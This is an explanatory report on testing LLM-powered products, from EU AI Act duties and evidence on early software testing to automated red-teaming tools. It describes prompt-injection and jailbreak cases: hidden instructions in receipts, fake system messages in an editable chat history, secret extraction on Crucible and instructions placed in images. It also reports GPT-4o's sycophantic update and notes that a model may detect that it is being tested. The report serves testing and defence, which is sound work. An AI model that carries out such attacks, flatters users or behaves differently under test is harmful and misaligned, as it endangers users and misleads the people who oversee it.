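### Which duties remain for the retailer's assistant

High-risk uses include AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's summary, but ordinary customer service is not on the list. AI can also be classed as high-risk if it is a safety component, but the amended Act explicitly excludes AI used only for convenience or non-safety user assistance from that category.

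If the assistant is not a high-risk system, the retailer has no duty to test it under Article 9, monitor it under Article 72 or report incidents under Article 73. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes put the customer in hospital. The harm would fit the Act's definition of a serious incident, but Article 73 would not require the retailer to report it.

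Under the AI Act, the retailer must still tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, follow the rules on marking AI-generated content, support its staff's understanding of AI and avoid banned practices such as harmful manipulation. The Act's duties for this product do not include a general requirement to test it against attacks. Data protection law also applies, for example if the assistant sends one customer's address to another.

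A new feature could make the retailer's assistant high-risk, for example if it assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. From December 2027, the retailer would have to test such a feature before offering it. The best time to check is at the design stage, when the retailer can still leave the credit decision to a separate system or accept the extra duties.

From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans the release of certain systems that can generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and a virtual fitting room could be one of them. The ban covers products made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Ordinary try-on tools remain legal. But the retailer could hardly know whether its safeguards were adequate without trying to get around them, so it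 has a strong legal reason to do adversarial testing before release, even if its product is outside the high-risk class. The provider must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

### How many tests, how strong and how soon

Even for high-risk products, Article 9 leaves the provider to decide **how many tests** to run. It requires a threshold but does not specify how confident the provider must be of having met it. Suppose a provider sets a limit of one wrongful payment in 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. Running 300 independent tests without a failure would be weak evidence of meeting that limit, because a product that fails five times as often as the limit allows would still have about a 22% chance of passing them all. The provider would need roughly 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below the limit.

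**The strength of the attacks** is also unspecified. A tester could send each malicious receipt once, or spend a week rewriting it until the assistant pays. The two approaches could produce very different failure rates for the same product, so a threshold is hard to interpret unless the provider also states how hard its testers tried.

Article 9 sets no minimum interval between testing and release. It does require providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, which favours early testing. But a provider could leave its tests until the day before launch and still satisfy the requirement to test before release. Technical standards may eventually supply more precise rules. Until then, an authority that thinks a provider tested too little or too late can argue that the provider's approach was not "appropriate", but it cannot cite a numerical minimum in Article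 9.

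## Has testing earlier paid off in ordinary software?

Developers of ordinary software have automated their early tests for decades, so the record is longer than for LLM-powered products, but it is mixed. Security scanners used early in development find real flaws but also miss a large share. There is little good data to support the best-known economic argument for testing early, that a mistake costs many times more to fix later.

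### Where "shift left" comes from

Project plans usually run from design on the left to release on the right, so testing earlier is called "shift-left testing". The phrase goes back to *Shift-Left Testing* (Smith, 2001), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. Larry Smith was a tester at Digital, later part of Compaq, when the company replaced the login code of its Tru64 UNIX operating system. Testers there normally waited for a finished build, tested it and reported bugs to the developers' managers.

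Smith joined the login project on its first day. He wrote the test specification while the developers wrote the functional one, and asked them to have the new code log certain messages. These messages, which would have been hard to add later, let a program check that a login had gone through the new code. His tests were ready before the login code was, so he ran them on the developers' idle machines and took each bug straight to whoever had written the code.

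He reported that bugs that used to take days to fix took minutes, and that he did about ten times as much testing on each build. This is one engineer's account of his own success, with no other project for comparison. He also saved the time mostly by bypassing the bug-tracking system and the managers, which a tester could do at any stage.

"Shift left" now covers three changes that a company can make separately: testing sooner, building automated tests into developers' tools, and making developers responsible for testing. Smith wanted tests to start sooner and to need no human judgement, but he thought developers were bad at finding bugs and that any who were good at it should become testers. The retailer could test sooner without making the other two changes by paying an outside red team to attack its plans on paper. It could also automate thousands of attacks but not run them until the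 day before launch, in which case testing would be automated but would not start any sooner.

In security, the phrase often refers to scanners that run in CI. Shen, Pillai and colleagues (2023), in *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects*, describe such scanners as part of a trend towards assessing security throughout development instead of at fixed intervals. GitHub's CodeQL is one of the most popular. Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel (2026), in *An In-Depth Analysis of the CodeQL Ecosystem*, examined the automated workflows of more than 40,000 code repositories and found that the share of Go projects using CodeQL rose from 5% in 2020 to 31% in 2025. Among Python projects, the share reached 16%.

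Developers may not act on a scanner's warnings even when it is installed. According to *An Empirical Study of Rule-Based and Learning-Based Approaches* (2021), earlier research found developers reluctant to use these tools because the tools produce too many warnings, are hard to customise and explain too little.

### The claim that late fixes cost far more

Smith called it "well known" that bugs are cheaper to fix when caught early, but gave no source. The usual source is Barry Boehm, a software engineer who published cost figures in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He drew on large systems at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and the defence contractor TRW. In his chart, the cost of fixing a mistake rises about a hundredfold before delivery in a large project, and much less in a small one.

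The reasoning behind the curve is sensible. If a sentence in the requirements is wrong, developers may write hundreds of lines of code that depend on it, and others may write test cases and manual pages based on it. Whoever corrects the sentence a year later has to correct all of that too.

The figures themselves are harder to defend. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation back to Boehm's book or his related papers. The underlying data points were unpublished, and in two of his four sources it was unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money. Later writers added figures with even less support. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sets of multiples as the results of "studies", but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's came from real project data. Four were fictitious examples, and one set, which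 rises from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, had no stated source.

Boehm may still have been right about the 1970s, when programmers worked with punch cards. Other reports from real projects disagree with each other. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that late fixes in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, while NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that the time to fix some non-critical defects rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours. Menzies and colleagues couldn't get the raw data for either report.

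In a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Wilson (2021) admits he taught the curve for more than twenty years, and says he found it in all four of the undergraduate textbooks he still owned.

O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?* quotes Kent Beck, a pioneer of agile development, who argued that if the cost of changes rises slowly over a project, a team should make its decisions as late as it can. On that view, early testing might waste money, because the team would test things it was about to change.

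### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects that finished between 2006 and 2014, after excluding 41 that had recorded fewer than 30 defects. The projects included banking systems, shopping websites and medical devices. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their working time to the minute, minus interruptions. They also record the phase in which each defect was introduced and the phase in which it was removed.

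To estimate the effort per defect, the researchers divided the total time spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects it dealt with. If three people spend half an hour each on a review and deal with six defects, each defect takes 15 minutes. The figure covers finding the problem, fixing it and checking the fix. Because the effort per defect looks high when a slow test finds only a few defects, the method may overstate the effort of late fixes.

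Even so, the median times barely rose:

| Origin of the mistake | Median effort at the earliest check | Median effort in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 13 minutes |

The highest median in the data was 33 minutes, for mistakes in the requirements that surfaced when developers combined their code. The only statistically significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes each in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing, where developers test small pieces of code.

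These results are strong evidence against a hundredfold rise within projects of this kind, but weaker evidence against a twofold rise. The effort to fix requirements mistakes nearly doubled by system testing, and one in ten of those mistakes took more than two hours, but the times varied so much that the increase could have been due to chance.

A more serious limit is that the teams in the sample already tested early. Under the Team Software Process, developers review their own work against a checklist and colleagues then inspect it, and these teams removed 44% of their defects before anyone started coding. The study therefore shows that a defect which slips past such checks is usually easy to fix later, but not what happens to a team that leaves all its checking until the end. Two of the four researchers also worked for the institute that developed the process, as they disclose.

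Most of the projects were small, with a median of six people and about two months of work. The researchers ignored severity, so a typing error in a comment counted as much as a security hole. The data also stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older papers reported steep rises before delivery too, so the effect should have been visible. That is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but the study still did not measure the cost of repairing a released product.

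The pattern was similar in one large project. Shape of Code's *Time-to-fix when mistake discovered in a later project phase* (2020), a blog post, analyses 7,503 fixes to safety-critical avionics software. Later fixes took slightly longer, but the number of phases between mistake and fix explained only 6% of the variation in time. Accounting for who made the fix raised that to 14%. Another post on the same blog points out that finding mistakes early also takes effort, since people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try out working software.

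### How many flaws early scanners find

A static analyser reads a program's code without running it and flags patterns that tend to be dangerous. Developers can use it from the first file they write, so it is a clear example of an early automated security test.

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on 27 programs containing 192 known, real vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities missed ranged from 47%, under the most generous way of counting, to 80%. Combining tools reduced the share missed to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged for someone to check by about 15 percentage points. Many earlier studies had reported detection rates of around 80% on artificial bugs, which researchers plant in code to test such tools.

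Those rates may still overstate how well the tools perform. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. A useful detector should raise fewer alerts after the repair. Semgrep, one of the three, raised an alert on 47% of the vulnerable snapshots and 48% of the repaired ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every version of every tool scored between 0.495 and 0.526. Tang and colleagues counted any alert in the files changed by the repair as a detection, so some detections were unrelated to the vulnerability.

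They also found that a clean result may mean very little. All 20,000 Semgrep runs ended in "success", so a developer who looked only at the green tick in CI would have seen no problem. But 113 of the runs had scanned no files, and in 79% of the cases they scored, the tool had failed to read part of the code, run out of time on a rule or hit a similar problem.

Noirot Ferrand and McDaniel tested whether a scanner could have flagged known vulnerabilities in time. They ran CodeQL on more than 7,000 of them and counted an alert only if it described a similar weakness, appeared close to the lines that developers later repaired, and disappeared after the repair. CodeQL produced such alerts for a little over 50 vulnerabilities, or about 1%.

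All these studies share a bias that makes scanners look worse than they are. They use published vulnerabilities, which got past whatever checks the developers had. If a scanner warns a developer about a flaw and the developer fixes it promptly, the flaw never enters the data. The rates therefore show how well scanners find the flaws that tend to escape those checks, but little about how many flaws scanners prevent.

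Early tests can't detect some flaws. *Fuzzers* feed unusual inputs to a running program, so they can't be used until the program runs. In *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025), static analysers alone found 30 of 112 real vulnerabilities, fuzzers alone found 33, both found ten, and no tool found the other 39. A team that stopped after static analysis, the earlier kind of test, would have missed the 33 that only fuzzers found. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), which compared techniques on one Java application, also found that each technique caught vulnerabilities the others missed.

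Other flaws develop over several changes. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (Majumdar, 2026) collects 15 Python vulnerabilities that each took at least two harmless-looking changes to create, over a median of 58 days. Two common scanners caught two of the 15 when checking each change as developers made it, and four when checking the whole program afterwards. Majumdar chose these cases for their difficulty, so the rates don't apply to vulnerabilities in general. A flaw could develop the same way in the retailer's assistant if the retailer let it read uploaded receipts in March and connected the refund tool in May. Neither change looks dangerous by itself, but together they let a hidden instruction in a receipt trigger a payment.

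In one of those 15 cases, more than 200 entry points to a program had no permission check. The scanner flagged a password-like key in the code but did not detect the missing checks, because its rules match dangerous code and cannot identify an absent safeguard. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) reviewed 246 static security analysers and found that most concentrate on a small set of well-known weaknesses.

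Better rules help CodeQL find more vulnerabilities. Its standard rules found 24 of the known vulnerabilities in one Java test set, or 38.7%. In *QLPro* (2025), rules written by language models raised that to 41, or 66.1%. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### What carries over to LLM-powered products

Saving repair time looks like a weak reason to test an LLM-powered product early. A developer can rewrite a sentence in the system prompt in ten minutes and put it live the same afternoon. Teams interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues found that working out which sentence to rewrite can take much longer, and the new wording can break something else. Both problems exist in week two of a project as well as in week forty. Nobody seems to have timed such fixes phase by phase, as Menzies and colleagues did for ordinary software.

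The harm done before a fix depends on how often the product fails, how serious each failure is and how long the failures continue. If the retailer's assistant wrongly refunds $80 five times a day and nobody notices for a month, the retailer loses $12,000, even though the edit that stops the refunds may take only ten minutes. The retailer can sometimes recover money, but editing the prompt can't undo the harm if the assistant sends a customer's address to a violent former partner.

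Tang and colleagues cite a study of ordinary software in which attacks on previously unknown flaws went undisclosed for 312 days on average. Customers may notice failures in an LLM-powered product sooner because they see its answers, but a fraudster who has found a way to get refunds won't report it.

Repair cost still matters for flaws in the design. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a system's architecture may be too expensive to change. Their data provide little evidence on this, because most of their projects were so short. For an agent, the equivalent mistake is giving it too much access. Suppose the retailer gives its assistant an account that can read every customer's orders, and over the next year builds a delivery tracker, a complaints tool and a sales report on the same account. Switching off the account takes a minute but breaks all three. Replacing it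 with narrower permissions means rebuilding and retesting each of them, which is the kind of spreading repair work that Boehm's curve describes.

For most other failures, then, the case for early testing rests more on exposure than on repair cost. But exposure begins at launch, so a prompt injection that testers find in week two harms no more customers than one they find and fix the day before release. Exposure is therefore a reason to test before launch, but a reason to test *early* only if late findings tend to go live unfixed. Some practitioners in the earlier interviews said this happens, but there were too few interviews to show how often.

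Early tests also reduce exposure only if they find the failures that would have caused the harm, and the scanners' record gives no reason to assume they will. The retailer can also limit the damage without finding the fault. Starting with 1% of conversations would cut wrongful refunds from five a day to one every 20 days, and a $20 limit on automatic refunds would cut the loss from each one by three-quarters.

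## How do automated adversarial tests work during development, and what do they miss?

Automated adversarial tests can quickly repeat known attacks every time developers change a product. They are much less likely to find rare failures, flaws in the software around the model, or attacks that nobody thought to include.

### One automated run

Suppose a developer at the retailer adds a sentence to the assistant's system prompt: "If a customer is upset about a late parcel, offer a refund straight away." The retailer wants fewer complaints, but the new sentence might also make it easier to get refunds for parcels that arrived.

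The developer submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it goes live. The CI system then starts the tests, which can be run with Promptfoo, an open-source program that OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide points developers to. The sample settings in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* start the ordinary tests whenever someone changes a prompt file, but run the adversarial tests only once a day, at midnight. If the team approved the edit at noon, customers could be using the new version for twelve hours before the first simulated attack on it. An edit to the returns policy wouldn't start even the ordinary tests, because the sample settings run them only after changes to the prompts or Promptfoo's own configuration file. A team that notices these gaps can change the settings.

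Next, the tool generates attacks. Promptfoo's *Architecture* divides this work between plugins, which each produce inputs for one kind of failure, and strategies, which determine how to deliver them. A strategy might encode the message or spread the attack over several turns. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists several plugins that suit the retailer. They test whether a product makes business commitments without supervision, shows one user another user's data, or follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its documents. An LLM writes the inputs using a description of the product's purpose. By default it writes five per plugin, all in English, so a retailer with Polish customers has to request attacks in Polish.

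If the tool writes new attacks for every run, the pass rate can change just because the attacks changed. To learn whether the new sentence made the assistant worse, the developer should run the same saved attacks several times on both the old and new versions.

Promptfoo can then send each attack to a bare model, to the web address of a finished application, or through a browser as a customer would. A bare model has no refund tool to misuse, so a realistic test needs a copy of the whole assistant, with invented orders and a refund tool that moves no money.

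An LLM judge, GPT-5 by default, reads each answer and marks it pass or fail. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* warns that the judge fails good answers and passes bad ones when it has too little information about the product. For instance, it would need the delivery records to grade the retailer's refunds.

Finally, a release gate passes or blocks the change. One of Promptfoo's sample gates blocks it if any test fails, and another requires a 95% pass rate. Langfuse, which makes software for testing LLM-powered products, describes a policy that blocks a release only if a test that used to pass now fails. This policy is practical for a team with a long list of known problems, but a dangerous failure can stay on that list indefinitely. Microsoft's *Integrate evaluations into GitHub Actions* describes a workflow that posts the results on the pull request and lets the team decide.

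Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, a guide for agent developers, recommends saving any attack that works as a regression test.

### How Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT differ

Promptfoo writes attacks for a particular product, while garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, relies more on a library of tests for weaknesses that many products share. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* reports more than 190 "probes", each of which sends prompts meant to cause a certain kind of failure, such as leaking the system prompt. Detectors for each probe check the answers for that failure. By default, garak runs all its active probes, sends every prompt five times and prints a failure rate for each probe.

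Because garak works on a bare model, the retailer could use it to compare suppliers before writing any instructions. To test for refund fraud, the retailer would probably have to write its own probe.

PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI red team, is more of a set of components that testers assemble themselves. A tester chooses an objective, such as getting the assistant to reveal an address, and then combines prompts from Microsoft's collections, converters that translate or disguise them, attacks that run over several turns, and scorers that grade the results. This suits an investigation in which one finding leads to the next. Microsoft has also added a command-line scanner, so PyRIT now overlaps with the other two tools. All three can attack a finished application and adapt an attack to its earlier answers.

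### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose a product fails in a share *p* of conversations and a team runs *n* tests. Each test has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the retailer's assistant pays a wrongful refund in one of every 2,000 conversations, a suite of 200 tests has only a 9.5% chance of catching it. At 50,000 conversations a day, the same fault would produce 25 wrongful refunds.

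The formula also gives the number of tests a team must run without a failure to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives about 3/*p*, or about 6,000 tests for a rate of one in 2,000.

| Failure rate | Chance that 200 tests show it | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Failures per day in 50,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 98% | 150 | 1,000 |
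| 1 in 200 | 63% | 600 | 250 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 9.5% | 6,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1% | 60,000 | 2.5 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the tests are independent, that the judge is always right, and that the product behaves the same way in tests as with customers. The last assumption may be wrong if the model detects that it is being tested. The most important assumption is that the test inputs resemble real conversations.

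Adversarial tests break this last assumption on purpose, which can make rare failures much easier to find. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a receipt with a hidden instruction, and the assistant obeys half of these instructions, its overall failure rate is one in 2,000. A test of 200 ordinary conversations would probably find no failures, but a test with ten malicious receipts would have a 99.9% chance of exposing the problem. If nobody thinks to test receipts, though, even 6,000 tests of other kinds will miss the flaw, and the 95% confidence won't be justified.

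Automated tests can also easily produce results that aren't independent. Two hundred answers collected by garak may come from only 40 prompts, which makes them weaker evidence than answers to 200 different prompts. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, the tool by default stores a model's answers for up to 14 days and reuses them when the same request is repeated. A developer who reruns a suite to confirm its results may therefore get stored answers instead of new ones, unless they turn caching off.

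garak can calculate confidence intervals for its results, as NVIDIA's *CLI reference for garak* explains. Such an interval shows how much a failure rate might vary by chance. It can't account for attacks that are missing from the suite.

### Sending the same prompt a hundred times

A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured this by sending about 90 risky prompts from a public benchmark to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt three times in a shallow test and 100 times in a deep test. The main comparison used a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's answers least random.

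The four models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 in the shallow test. In the deep test, every model failed at least once on some prompts that had looked perfectly safe in the shallow test. This was almost inevitable, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 14% chance of failing at least once in three tries and a 99% chance in 100. More usefully, the deep test found failures in many more of the 18 risk categories than the shallow test had suggested, so a team that relied on three tries would have ignored whole categories that needed attention.

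The results also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. When Broadwater counted only harmful answers, Gemma failed about 5,400 times per 100,000 answers and GPT-OSS about 1,300 times. When Broadwater also counted gibberish and answers to requests the model should have refused, Gemma's figure rose to 19,500 and GPT-OSS's to 7,800. Most of GPT-OSS's increase was gibberish, which in a shop assistant would usually be a quality problem rather than a safety problem.

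The retailer should not expect thousands of failures per 100,000 conversations, because every prompt in this experiment was risky, while most customers only ask where their parcel is. Broadwater also tested bare models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a product with its own filters and instructions would fail.

Sending 90 prompts 100 times each takes as many queries as sending 9,000 different prompts once. The estimates in this experiment settled after about 20 to 50 repetitions, so going further may not be worth it. Repeating a prompt makes sense when a team wants to check whether a repair stopped a known attack, but a team searching for new weaknesses needs varied prompts.

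### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the assistant answers all 200 tests correctly, but the LLM judge wrongly fails 1% of good answers. If a single failure blocks a change, the gate will block this one 87% of the time. This adds to the trouble teams already have fitting agents into CI.

With a 95% gate, the judge's mistakes would almost never block a change, because it would have to wrongly fail eleven answers instead of the expected two. But the gate would also let through a product with ten real failures, even if it gave away a customer's address in all ten. To avoid this, a team could block a change whenever the test records show a forbidden refund or a leaked address, which ordinary code can check, and have a person read the answers that the judge failed for subtler reasons.

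Reading the flagged answers takes longer as the suite grows. In a run of 6,000 tests on a product that fails once in 2,000, the same judge would flag about 60 good answers by mistake, along with three real failures. If it also missed one bad answer in five, the team would need 7,500 clean tests instead of 6,000 to rule out that failure rate.

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a small demonstration by the security company NVISO, shows how much one missed failure can matter. NVISO built a deliberately weak chatbot that could fetch documents and send email. The chatbot told the model what each user was allowed to do, but no code enforced those limits. Promptfoo, an automated testing tool, ran attacks that tried to get an ordinary user past them and reported that 93.3% of the tests had passed. A person who read the answers found a break that the tool's automated judge had missed,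 which lowered the figure to 86.7%. The percentages fit a run of 15 tests, in which the correction would have doubled the known breaks from one to two.

Changing the judge can change the test results even when the product stays the same. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that the attack success rate a scanner reports (the share of attacks that work) depends on which judge grades the answers. A retailer that replaces its judge should have the new one grade the old answers too, or it won't know whether the assistant has improved.

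Judges also do better on some subjects than on others. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team found that LLM judges were good at simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Whether two cleaning products are safe to mix is also a specialised question, so the retailer should have a chemist check the judge's verdicts.

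Teams can measure a judge's errors directly. NVIDIA's *Detector Quality Metrics* reports an F1 score for garak's detectors. F1 combines the share of flagged outputs that are real failures with the share of real failures that the detector flags. When the retailer checks its own judge against human verdicts, the sample needs enough bad answers, because a judge that passes everything would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of the answers were bad.

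### Do people or programs find more?

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to attack LLMs on Crucible, a website run by the company Dreadnode. Users try to solve challenges, such as extracting a secret string that the model has instructions to protect. The data cover 1,674 users and 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

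Mulla and colleagues report a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. They counted each user's work on a challenge as one case, which was a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Users used automation in 347 cases, and in 187 of those they also attacked by hand.

Persistence probably explains much of the gap. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. The researchers also classified sessions partly by the number of requests, labelling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. A user who lost interest after three tries therefore counted as a manual failure. People who write programs to attack a challenge may also be more skilled than those who don't. But users had more reason to automate the hard challenges, which would lower the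 automated success rate.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Selection explains part of this gap too, because people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

Two of the attacks show the strengths of automated and human testing. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a database with a secret table named "concessions". An automated session tried 613 variations without success. The 614th misspelled the name as "confessions" inside a comment, and the chatbot printed the table's contents. Few people would have kept going that long. In another challenge, a person needed only 12 attempts to get the secret, by asking the model for a riddle about a string beginning with "g" but telling it to write only the answer, which was the secret.

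The chatbot's answer in the database challenge began with "Request not permitted" and then listed the table. A judge that looked only for a refusal would have passed it. Crucible avoids this problem by checking whether the user has obtained the secret. The retailer can do something similar by putting an invented address in its test data and searching the answers for it.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with ideas and programs try out the variations. Their own figures don't show that this works best, since users who only automated solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined automation with manual work solved 63.1%. But some of the second group may have turned to automation after failing to solve a challenge by hand, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the advice.

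Microsoft's red team reached a similar view after testing more than 100 products. It used to test entirely by hand and now also uses PyRIT, a tool that lets it try many more attacks and estimate how often each one works. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to decide which risks matter, plan attacks on the whole system and judge answers that depend on culture or emotion. They give no success rates for either people or programs, so their view is informed opinion. But the team makes PyRIT, so it has little reason to exaggerate the tool's limits.

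Several of their cases would be hard for a standard suite to find. One model that could read images usually refused harmful requests in typed text, but often complied when the testers put the instructions on a picture. That model would have scored well on a suite with only text attacks. The retailer's assistant accepts photographs of receipts, so it could have the same weakness.

In another operation, the testers combined several small weaknesses. They used prompts in less common languages to learn the names of a product's internal functions. Then they planted an instruction that led the product to write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A tool that grades one answer at a time might record the first step as a minor leak without following it up.

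The team also poses as users with no bad intentions. Its testers have held long conversations with a chatbot as someone grieving or thinking of self-harm, and they are working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for telling acceptable answers from risky ones. Until a company has such guidelines, it can give an LLM judge little instruction on how to grade these answers.

### Flaws outside the conversation

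Some of the most serious weaknesses in an LLM-powered product are in the ordinary software around the model. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes how Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, tested a bank's chatbot before its release. The testers found an exposed interface through which they could take control of the database server.

The testers also noticed that the chatbot's web page sent the conversation history back to the server in a form that users could edit. They added fake system messages to it. The model treated them as genuine and ignored its original instructions, and the testers were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts.

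A test suite that only sends messages through the chat window would have missed both problems. Promptfoo offers a plugin that simulates a manipulated history, so an automated test could cover the second problem, but only if someone selects the plugin and connects the tool to the part of the product that receives the history. The exposed interface is a job for ordinary security testing.

Daniels and Muneer recommend signing the conversation history, so that the server can detect changes to it, and discarding any system message that comes from the user's side. Ordinary code can enforce both rules, and a conventional test can check them whenever the code changes. This case shows that a better system prompt would not have been enough, but one case can't show how common such flaws are, and Mandiant sells this kind of assessment.

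Bullwinkel and colleagues report a comparable flaw in a video-processing product. It used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. No set of hostile prompts would have revealed the flaw, because the model played no part in the attack.

### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run, and because the inputs stay the same, a team can compare this week's product with last week's. But a real attacker reads the assistant's reply and adapts. If the assistant asks for an order number, the attacker supplies one. If it refuses a refund, the attacker asks for store credit. Fixed lists therefore understate what an adapting attacker can achieve, and they may understate it more as developers fix the specific weaknesses the list tests.

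Adaptive tests imitate this behaviour. In Promptfoo's version, an LLM reads the product's answer and writes a follow-up attack, repeating this until an attack succeeds or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. When NVISO switched to this method, its chatbot's pass rate fell from 86.7% to 73.3%. If each run had 15 tests, that is a difference of two tests, which is too small to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

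Passing an adaptive test means only that the product withstood a certain number of attempts by a particular attacking model. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once, and one who learns from each refusal should do better.

Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. In the same Crucible data, users succeeded in about 2% of attempts and 49% of cases. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* estimates that choices about which prompts to use and what to count as an attempt or a success can change the rate by 50 percentage points or more. *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* argues that many conclusions about which system is safer are based on comparisons of unlike things.

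Adaptive tests cost more to run, since each one may need dozens of messages, and their results vary more from run to run. A team can reasonably run the fixed list on every change and the adaptive tests overnight and before each release. It would then need to hold back risky changes, such as a new tool, until the overnight results are in.

### Which failures can early automated tests find?

The ratings below are rough judgements, not measured detection rates. They assume that the retailer runs the tests before launch and that someone checks the judge's work.

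| Type of failure | Chance of finding it early | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool accepts another customer's order number | High | A conventional code test, as soon as the tool exists |
| A known attack works again after a change to the prompt | High | The saved attack, repeated several times |
| The assistant produces hate speech or other plainly harmful text | Fairly high | Ready-made prompts, in every language that customers use |
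| The assistant obeys a hidden instruction in a receipt | Medium | The connected product, and a tester who thinks of receipts and images |
| An attacker succeeds after many attempts | Medium | Adaptive attacks with a generous limit |
| The assistant gives dangerous specialist advice | Medium | An expert to write the tests and check the judge |
| The assistant responds badly to a customer in distress | Low to medium | Long conversations and human judgement |
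| An attacker combines several small weaknesses | Low | A skilled person who can plan an attack on the whole system |
| The software around the model has a security flaw | Low with hostile prompts alone | Conventional security testing of the whole application |
| An ordinary conversation goes wrong once in 2,000 times | Low | About 6,000 realistic tests and a very accurate judge |
| A fraudulent request reads exactly like an honest one | Very low from the text alone | A check against the delivery records |
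| Customers use the product in a way that nobody imagined | Very low | Real users |
| Someone introduces a fault after launch | None before the change | The same tests again after every change, including edits to documents |

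## Why did AI companies' own tests miss failures that users found?

After a failure, some companies publish a postmortem explaining what went wrong and why nobody stopped it sooner. Postmortems by OpenAI and Anthropic point to four main causes: nobody had written a test for the behaviour, a test was too narrow, staff tested a different version from the one customers used, or the company went ahead despite a warning. Both companies train their own models and sell products built on them, so they can test far more of the system than a retailer that pays to use another company's model.

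### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem because it could harm users' mental health.

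The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reward signals score the answers a model writes during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

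Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the model's personality and of skills such as maths and coding. It also ran safety evaluations and an A/B test with a small number of users. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well tested the model by talking to it. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some of the expert staff testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

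None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide, but a model could answer those well and still encourage someone to quit a job in anger.

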